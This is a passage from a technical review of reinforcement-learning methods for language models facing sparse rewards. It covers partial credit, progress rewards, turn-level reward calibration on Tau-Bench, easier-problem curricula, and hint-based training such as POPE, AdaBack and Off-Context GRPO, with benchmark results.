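The variance is large when the prover distinguishes clearly between the model's possible next steps. The other term is negative when the prover favours steps that make the model, $\pi$, less likely to succeed. A good prover therefore separates good steps from bad ones without conflicting too much with how those steps affect the model's own chance of success.

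One simple prover gives the model $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them does. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt after one step and a 20 per cent chance after another. The difference between the prover's success rates after the two steps is 15 percentage points with one attempt, 40 with four and 19 with 32. In tests that used the scores to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked best for the smallest Gemma model.

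In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7 per cent over final-answer rewards for models with two and nine billion parameters. With progress rewards, the models also needed only about a sixth as many samples to reach a given accuracy. The two-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although both soon became stronger than the prover. The trained model also solved substantially more of the problems that its starting version had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

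Progress rewards still need a prover that sometimes succeeds. They failed on star graphs (covered in the next section), where the base model never found a correct answer.

### Badly calibrated rewards for each turn

Agents that hold conversations and use tools take many intermediate steps that could be rewarded. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) studied such rewards using Tau-Bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

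Their initial scheme looked reasonable. A tool call that exactly matched the reference solution earned 1, a close match earned between 0.5 and 0.99, looking up information earned 0.3, and any other change to the database earned 0.1. Errors and duplicate calls cost a little. They used MT-GRPO, which compares rewards across a group separately at each turn and then adds the advantage for the final result. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30.5 billion parameters, were:

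| Training | Steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
| GRPO, final result only | 480 | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO, final result only | 60 | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, initial rewards for each turn | 187 | 54.0% |
| The same rewards, with a different advantage formula | 251 | 56.5% |
| Recalibrated rewards | Not stated | 69.5% |

The initial rewards left the model worse than before training, and 14 points worse than MT-GRPO with no turn rewards. Modecrua and colleagues examined 5,952 rollouts to find out why. Lookups made up almost the same share of turns in successful and failed conversations (50.1 and 50.0 per cent), so rewarding them could not help the model tell good behaviour from bad. An agent needs to look up a booking before changing it, but agents that later fail also do this.

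Training also discouraged lookups, which the designers had meant to encourage by rewarding them. A lookup had an average advantage of 0.05 from its own reward, but adding the advantage for the final result brought the total to −0.65.

To correct this, the researchers set each reward according to how strongly that kind of turn correlated with success, then checked that the resulting advantages had the intended sign. Lookups no longer earned a reward, and database changes outside the reference solution received a penalty of 0.1. They also fixed the comparison of tool calls, which had produced false matches, and gave the final result less weight in each turn's advantage.

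A turn's correlation with success is an imperfect measure of its contribution. A kind of tool call that occurs mainly in easy tasks will correlate with success even if it does nothing to cause it. The method by Setlur and colleagues comes closer to measuring a step's effect because it compares the prover's chances of success just before and just after the step.

The 14-point loss is also weaker evidence against turn rewards than it appears. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70 per cent of it to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the run that rewarded only the final result. The remaining four points or so could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 50 tasks with four attempts at each. Verma repeats the 14-point figure as a warning about turn rewards without mentioning the learning rate.

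A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. It scored 63.8 per cent before training, 64.6 with the final-result reward only, 57.3 with the initial turn rewards and 66.7 with the recalibrated ones. Recalibration beat the final-result reward by about two points with this model and by 1.5 points with the larger one. These results are stronger evidence that recalibration repairs a bad scheme than that turn rewards are better than rewarding only the final result.

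### When to use partial credit

Two conditions explain most of these results: whether the model already fully succeeds often enough for training to sample those successes, and whether partial success makes full success more likely.

| | Training already samples full success | Training almost never samples full success |
|---|---|---|
| Partial success leads towards it | Either reward can work, and partial credit may speed up the start | Partial credit first, then all or nothing, as with the HAS puzzles |
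| Partial success leads away from it | All or nothing, as with some unequal pairs of instructions | Neither reward is likely to work |

Before training, a developer can estimate whether the first condition holds by sampling many answers from the base model and measuring how often they fully succeed. This rate can be near zero even when every part of the task is fairly easy, as in the earlier ten-step example.

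The second condition is harder to judge in advance. A short trial with partial credit can help if the developer tracks full success separately from the reward. If both rise, the partial successes are probably leading toward full ones. If only the reward rises, the result is ambiguous. On HAS, full successes were still very rare at the end of the warm-up, but training with the all-or-nothing reward then worked. PREPEND looked similar at that stage, and the model never solved it. Switching to the all-or-nothing reward and training for several hundred more steps may be the only way to distinguish these cases.

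Another option is the safeguard against reward hacking that Verma recommends, which pays for intermediate steps only when the final result is right. The reward then has the form

$$R=R_{\text{goal}}+g(R_{\text{goal}})\,R_{\text{extra}}$$

where $g$ is near zero for a wrong answer and larger for a right one.

But this makes the reward sparse again for a model that never succeeds, since every extra reward is then close to zero. Verma therefore suggests a gentler gate early in training, along with rewards for progress that a program can confirm. For example, the model would earn a reward when a form field contains the correct value, but not for clicking on the field.

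No form of partial credit helps if the model's attempts are all equally far from a solution, or if the only partial successes it can find do not lead to one. For example, a password checker that reports only success or failure gives no partial result to reward. In such cases, the model needs information beyond the scores on its own attempts at the task.

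## Easier problems, hints and worked solutions as routes to a first success

When every attempt at a task fails, developers can add easier tasks to the training set, show the model part of a solution, or train it on complete solutions. Each approach has helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

### Star graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh studied the problem with star graphs, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections and names the centre and the end of one branch. The model must write out the path between them, such as 4, 2, 7. The puzzle needs no outside knowledge and becomes harder with more or longer branches. The hard version had ten branches and ten nodes per path. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it, so every group was all-fail.

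Four methods stayed at zero on these graphs:

- a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation
- VinePPO, which estimates the value of each step from extra continuations
- progress rewards, which credit a step for raising a prover's chance of success
- best-of-N fine-tuning, which, like the pass@k objectives, aims for at least one success in several attempts

All four methods learned a version with three branches of three nodes, which the base model solved about 20 per cent of the time, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures. Best-of-N fine-tuning also failed on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which GRPO could learn. The penalties for failure in best-of-N fine-tuning became so large that the model began repeating the same characters.

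The model in training never solved a hard graph with progress rewards, even though one prover solved about 65 per cent of them and another about 85 per cent. At least half of the steps had a non-zero progress score, but the model's answers often degenerated into repetition. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the model, which would fit the theory that a prover helps only if it favours steps the model can build on.

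The model learned to solve the hard graphs, with no change to the algorithm, when half of its training set consisted of easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. The prover with 65 per cent accuracy had trained only on these easier graphs, so a large part of the skill carried over to the hard ones without any practice on them.

Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. In both cases the reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the training set and almost none of the hard half. With two branches of five nodes, it learned to search two branches and then answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to go back and try another branch. Correctly searching two of the ten branches in a hard graph would still find the right path a fifth of the time, so the two-branch habit cannot fully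 explain the failures there. The model probably also made mistakes on the longer branches.

For most tasks it is hard to know in advance which easy problems will teach the right method. Developers would not have needed to know this for star graphs, because a model trained on equal shares of all four kinds of graph learned them all, including the hard one. But Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one small model on one puzzle, and their approach requires easy problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

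### Easy problems that hold back hard ones

Qu and colleagues, however, found that adding easier problems lowered a model's eventual success on hard competition mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, each of which it had failed 128 times, and then repeated the training with 256 easier problems added, which the base model solved about 30 per cent of the time. With the easier problems, success on the hard ones rose faster at first but levelled off lower than without them. Adding problems that the base model solved about 60 per cent of the time did more harm.

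After training on hard problems alone, the model solved 13.6 per cent of them in a single attempt. It solved 8.2 per cent when 256 easy problems were added to the training set, and 2.2 per cent when about 1,000 were added. However, the easy problems raised its score on AIME 2025 from 49.6 per cent to 57.2 per cent with 256 and 61.9 per cent with about 1,000.

Performance on the hard problems may have suffered partly because they made up less of the training. But in Qu and colleagues' runs with hints, described below, success on hard problems in their original form kept rising even though these were only half of the training prompts.

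They attribute the plateau to *ray interference*, a term from *Ray Interference* (2019), which studied similar plateaus in deep reinforcement learning. It can arise when tasks share parameters, so that learning one can disturb another, and the policy generates its own training data, so that tasks it already does well supply most of the signal. As shown earlier, the gradient for a problem with success rate $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for a problem the model solves 30 per cent of the time and 0.001 for one it solves 0.1 per cent of the time. If the two problems pull the parameters in opposite directions, the easy one pulls about 210 times as hard. The factors become equal only when the model solves the easy problem 99.9 per cent of the time.

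Qu and colleagues isolated the effect by training on just two problems, one easy and one hard. With the hard problem alone, the model often received no reward until it solved the problem by chance, and training then quickly reinforced that success. Adding an unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one much slower. An equally easy but related problem was less harmful, though Qu and colleagues report a slight speed-up in the text but a slowdown in a figure caption. They judged relatedness by comparing numerical representations of the problems' text, which may not capture whether two problems need the same method.

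*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found similar interference on a larger scale. Training raised average single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks, but learning some problems made the model less likely to solve others, and accuracy with many attempts fell.

*Ray Interference* notes that interference can also be positive, when learning one task improves features that another needs. This apparently happened with the five-branch star graphs.

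### A theory of how progress passes to harder problems

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on a mixture of short and long tasks. The model is given a starting state and a list of $L$ operations to apply in order, like a list of turns for a Rubik's cube. The reward is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

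Their model is a simplified transformer with one attention layer, followed by a fixed network that already performs any single operation almost perfectly. Training only has to teach the attention layer to select the right operation at each step. Let $d$ be the number of possible states, and $\Delta$ the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Under the conditions of their proof, the success rate is approximately

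$$\frac{1}{d}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{d}\Big)\Delta^L$$

and the gradient, divided by the length of the task, is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$. The term $1/d$ is the chance of a lucky guess. The gradient is small when the model is too unreliable to finish the task, and small again when it has almost nothing left to learn:

| $\Delta$ | 5 operations | 15 operations | 45 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
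| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first, almost all the signal comes from the five-step tasks. By the time training on them has raised $\Delta$ to 0.9, the 15-step tasks also have a useful gradient, and they help raise $\Delta$ until the 45-step tasks begin to matter. Without the 15-step tasks, most of that further increase would have to come from the five-step tasks as their gradient faded. The table uses the same $\Delta$ for every length, but in the theory $\Delta$ is lower for longer tasks, because the attention layer has more operations to choose from.

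For this simplified model, Huang and colleagues proved three results:

- Reinforcement learning succeeds on tasks up to a *critical horizon* of $C$ steps, a constant that depends on the fixed network. Beyond $2C$ steps, the untrained model does no better than chance, and its gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.
- Supervised fine-tuning can learn much longer tasks, because it gives feedback on every intermediate state.
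- With a mixture of lengths, training eventually masters the longest task, but the waiting time between one length and the next depends on the ratio $R$ between them.

If $R$ is a constant of at least 2, the model starts to improve on each length while the previous one still supplies signal, which Huang and colleagues call a *relay*. If $R$ grows with the number of states, the model masters one length and then makes almost no progress on the next for a long time. Ignoring factors common to both cases, the wait grows like $d^{\,C-1}$ with such wide gaps and at most like $d^{\,CR/(C+R)-1}$ in a relay. With $C=10$, the exponent is 9 with wide gaps and about 0.67 in a relay with $R=2$. In both cases, the success rate on the next length rises quickly from 1 to 99 per cent.

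In a small simulation with 96 states, a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step tasks produced a relay. When the mixture contained only 5- and 35-step tasks, performance on the 35-step task stayed near zero throughout. The simulation used operations whose order does not matter, which the theorems exclude, so it illustrates the theory but does not test it exactly.

### Multiplication with language models

Huang and colleagues then trained real language models to multiply numbers, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt for 1,000 steps. When trained on numbers of a single length, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90 per cent accuracy on three-digit and four-digit numbers within 100 steps but stayed at zero on five-digit numbers throughout. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply numbers of four, five and six digits, and some of its skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits.

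Training on a mixture of lengths extended this range if the steps between lengths were small. With every length from three to nine digits, the smaller model learned the lengths roughly in order and solved some nine-digit problems. With only three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for a long time after the easiest length, and accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero. Nine-digit problems made up a seventh of the first mixture and a third of the second, so extra practice on the hardest problems cannot explain the first mixture's success.

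The comparison for the larger model is weaker because the hardest task changed along with the gaps between digit counts. The smooth mixture had tasks with 4, 6 and 10 digits, and the other had tasks with 4, 10 and 18.

These results suggest that the relay occurs in real language models, but the proofs do not cover such models. The theory also cannot be used to predict how large a gap is too large for a given task. In the theorem, a ratio of 2 is small enough for a relay, but going from three digits to six, also a ratio of 2, was too much for the smaller Qwen model. One reason may be that the work grows faster than the number of digits, since long multiplication needs 9 single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 36 for six-digit numbers.

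### Whether the theory reconciles the two results

The theory fits the star graphs fairly well. The hard graphs had about four times as many nodes as those with five branches of five nodes, and at least nine times as many as either kind that did not help. Adding all the kinds together filled in the range of difficulty. But size is only part of the explanation, because on the unhelpful graphs the model also learned methods that could not solve the hard ones.

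Huang and colleagues' theory explains less about the mathematics problems. Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems left the model worse at the hard ones than training on the hard ones alone. Explaining this requires negative interference, which the theory leaves out. In the theory, every task uses the same skill, so progress on short tasks can only help with long ones. Adding easy problems might do little good if the gap is too wide, but it should do no harm. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks differ only in length, while real problems may also need rarer skills or concern different subjects.

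The hard problems also differed in how much training signal they gave on their own. Training only on the hard star-graph problems gave none, so adding easy ones could not disrupt any progress. Qu and colleagues' model, trained only on its hard problems, eventually solved about a third of them within 16 attempts, so unrelated easy problems could compete with the weak signal the hard ones already gave.

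Easy problems thus seem most likely to help when they use the same method as the hard ones, increase gradually in difficulty, and supply a reward signal that would otherwise be missing. The Manufactoria experiments described earlier support the first condition, since only puzzles that resembled the harder family prepared the model for that family.

### Starting from part of a solution

A hint can make the hard problem itself easier. In the earlier ten-step example, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If a hint supplies the first six steps, the success rate rises to about 6 per cent. About 40 per cent of groups of eight attempts then contain at least one success, compared with 0.8 per cent without the hint.

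Qu and colleagues' method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), takes its hints from the beginnings of human solutions:

1. For each hard problem, the researchers try hints of several evenly spaced lengths on the base model.
2. They keep the shortest one that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. They add an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it ends.
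4. They train on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of the hard problems.

The model trains only on what it writes after the hint, so a longer hint would leave less for it to learn.

Practising with a hint can improve the model's success rate without the hint. In the example, if training makes each of the last four steps 90 per cent reliable, the success rate without the hint rises to about 1 per cent, ten times the original rate, even though the model has not practised the first six steps. The model can then succeed often enough on the original problem for ordinary training to reinforce the early steps too.

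Without the hint, the model still has to reach a point from which it can finish the solution, and it might never write anything like the human hint. Qu and colleagues argue that models that reason at length get around this problem by going back over their work. In a hinted rollout, the model often restates the problem, checks the hint or starts again from an earlier point, so it also practises from positions it could reach by itself.

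To test this explanation, they changed the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of the hint. With this instruction, the trained model did better on hinted problems but worse on unhinted ones. In one example, a model trained with the usual instruction used several ideas from the hint when it later solved the problem without the hint, while one trained with the new instruction used few. These results support the explanation, although the new instruction may have affected the model's reasoning in other ways.

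Hints raised success on the hard problems whether or not the training set also contained easy ones. In the table, each cell gives the result without hints and then with them:

| Training problems | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% | 31.0% → 37.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% | 37.2% → 38.1% |
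| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% | 37.0% → 40.5% |

The hard problems were part of the training set, so only the last column, from a student mathematics tournament, shows performance on new problems. Hints largely removed the harm from easy problems, probably because they gave the hard problems a stronger signal of their own. With about 1,000 easy problems, hints raised the AIME 2025 score only from 61.9 to 62.0 per cent.

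### The mismatch between training with hints and working without them

Developers want a model that solves the original problem, but a hinted rollout trains it on a different prompt. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, show with a toy example that the best policy for hinted prompts can be useless without hints. They also ran their own versions of three hint methods on 595 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all of 64 attempts. BREAD chooses its hints during training, and PrefixRL places the hint at the start of the model's answer instead of in the prompt. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on three benchmarks:

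| Method | 7B model | 3B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| BREAD | 29.5% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed hints | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive hints | 30.8% | 24.4% | 18.9% |

All three existing methods beat GRPO with the largest model, but only POPE did so with the two smaller ones, and by no more than half a point. Smaller models may be less able to apply what they learn from hinted prompts. The results for the smaller models come from single runs, so the small differences could be due to chance.

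Agrawal and colleagues' own method weights each token by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. A success that depended heavily on the hint then earns little credit. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, and the ratio applies to whole answers, the average weights are

$$\frac{p}{q}\ \text{for a success},\qquad \frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \text{for a failure}$$

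If $p$ is 0.1 per cent and $q$ is 25 per cent, the credit for a success falls on average to 0.4 per cent of its original value, while the penalty for a failure grows by a third.

This exact correction makes the average update the same as it would be without hints, which is tiny when $p$ is tiny. The gains therefore probably depend on the practical version, which applies the ratio to each token separately and clips it. The correction can also hold back learning on the hard problems. With the 3B model and fixed hints, the corrected method did better than POPE on the benchmarks but solved 1.3 per cent of the training problems in a single attempt, compared with 6.1 per cent for POPE.

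*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints for the first. The second model gets less reward when the first model's correct answers depend so heavily on the hint that they are unlikely to help it solve problems without one. The method did better than both GRPO and earlier hint methods.

### Adjusting the hint for each problem

A fixed hint may reveal too much as the model improves. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdaBack, which adjusts the hint for each problem. It keeps a range for the share of the solution to reveal, initially from 0 to 1, and draws a share $\rho$ at random from that range. If the model's average reward falls below a threshold, $\rho$ becomes the new minimum. Otherwise, $\rho$ becomes the new maximum and the minimum returns to zero. For example, if the model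 succeeds with 60 per cent of a solution, the next hint reveals between 0 and 60 per cent. If it then fails with 20 per cent, the range becomes 20 to 60 per cent. AdaBack occasionally gives no hint, so that the model also practises the original task.

Amani and colleagues built a puzzle to show that training with partial solutions as hints can succeed where both supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning fail. The model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. It can choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second is determined by that choice, the matching input bit and the previous pair. Random guessing gets all 16 pairs right about once in 65,536 attempts. If a hint supplies all but the last pair, a random guess is right half the time.

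A one-billion-parameter Llama model first learned the format from 1,024 worked examples, which were too few to teach it the rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning then earned only the small reward for correct formatting. With AdaBack, the model learned the puzzle in under 700 iterations. R3, an earlier method that trains on a fixed mixture of partial solutions, reached an average reward of 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

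AdaBack also improved results on school mathematics, including a version of GSM8K that joins two problems into one:

| Training | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | Joined problems, 1B | Joined problems, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 7.9% | 63.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 36.7% | 72.7% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| AdaBack | 39.2% | 73.3% | 8.5% | 49.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then AdaBack | 43.2% | 70.7% | 11.3% | 42.2% |

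Much of the gain over plain GRPO came from simply having worked solutions, since supervised fine-tuning on them also helped a great deal. R3 scored slightly higher than AdaBack on ordinary GSM8K, whose solutions divide easily into steps, but AdaBack did better on DeepScaleR, a harder dataset whose solutions are difficult to divide.

AdaBack did not help when the model could solve nearly all the training problems within a few hundred updates, as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did on the MATH dataset. It also suits small datasets better than large ones, because in a large dataset the model sees each problem only a few times and AdaBack has to set most hints from averages over other problems.

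Whether hints need adjusting may depend on the model. Qu and colleagues argue that fixed hints are enough for models that reason at length, because these models revisit earlier steps anyway, whereas Amani and colleagues' models wrote short solutions. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, fixed hints did slightly better than adaptive ones at all three model sizes and took less compute.

*Agent-G²* (2026) points out that nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics. It applies hints to agents by starting each rollout with the first part of an expert's sequence of actions. It varies the length of that part randomly around an average for similar tasks, and estimates that average from ordinary training rollouts.

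### Training on worked solutions

Developers with worked solutions could also train the model to reproduce them before reinforcement learning begins. This *supervised warm start* helped the Llama base models above, but it can damage a model that already has its own way of reasoning. When Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a warm start on complete human solutions, it solved only 2.0 per cent of the hard problems in a single attempt, compared with 13.6 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored 33.9 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 48.1 per cent for the original model.

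Human solutions are usually concise and leave out the false starts and checks that such a model relies on. Qu and colleagues found no good point to stop training on them. After many passes, the model had memorised the solutions and explored very little. After only a few passes, its entropy was high, and it could not reliably write in either its own style or that of the human solutions.

A compromise was to train the model on the opening of a human solution followed by the model's own successful continuation. The model then solved 5.1 per cent of the hard problems in a single attempt and scored 38.1 per cent on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning from this starting point solved barely more of the hard problems than ordinary training did, and entropy stayed low.

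Wu and colleagues trained the model on its own solutions instead of human ones. Their method, *reference-guided fine-tuning*, shows the model part of a human solution but tells it to derive the answer from the beginning. They keep the correct solutions and add correct ones that the model wrote without help. The model trains on this mixture before reinforcement learning, using only problems that it solves less than a quarter of the time. Training directly on human solutions gave much worse results in their experiments too, both before and after reinforcement learning.

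Reference-guided fine-tuning and Qu and colleagues' compromise both started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and in both the model saw part of a human solution and wrote a correct answer. But the compromise included the human opening in the training text, while reference-guided fine-tuning used only what the model wrote. Imitating human text may therefore be the harmful part, although the two experiments also used different problems and training settings.

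The benefit of reference-guided fine-tuning was modest. Each cell in the table gives two accuracies after reinforcement learning, the first with 16 rollouts per prompt and the second with 64. BeyondAIME is a harder set of 100 problems.

| Before reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.2% / 67.1% | 54.3% / 60.5% | 36.1% / 39.8% |
| Fine-tuning on unaided correct answers | 66.2% / 68.3% | 57.8% / 60.8% | 35.0% / 38.3% |
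| Reference-guided fine-tuning | 67.0% / 70.0% | 56.7% / 61.6% | 37.4% / 40.3% |

With 64 rollouts per prompt, it improved on the untuned model by 0.5 to 2.9 points. Moving from 16 rollouts to 64 helped the untuned model more, raising its score by 3.7 to 6.2 points. The runs with 64 rollouts per prompt used a quarter as many prompts, so the total number of rollouts in each training step stayed the same.

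The hints themselves helped the model solve relatively few additional problems. Wu and colleagues gave it 64 attempts at each of 4,428 olympiad problems with the first 80 per cent of a human solution as a hint, and 64 without. It solved 70.8 per cent of the problems with the hint and 68.6 per cent without it. These figures include 5.9 per cent that it solved only with the hint and 3.6 per cent that it solved only without it. Chance probably accounts for some of both groups, since a second set of 64 unhinted attempts would also have solved some problems that the first set missed.

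The model therefore failed on 29 per cent of the problems even when it could read most of the solution. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model being unable to follow some of the more advanced arguments and to the scoring program rejecting some sound proofs. Qu and colleagues also expect hints to fail when a model lacks knowledge that the problem requires. They suggest that developers may then have to turn the solution into something the model can learn from directly, but how to do this without causing memorisation or unstable training is still an open question.
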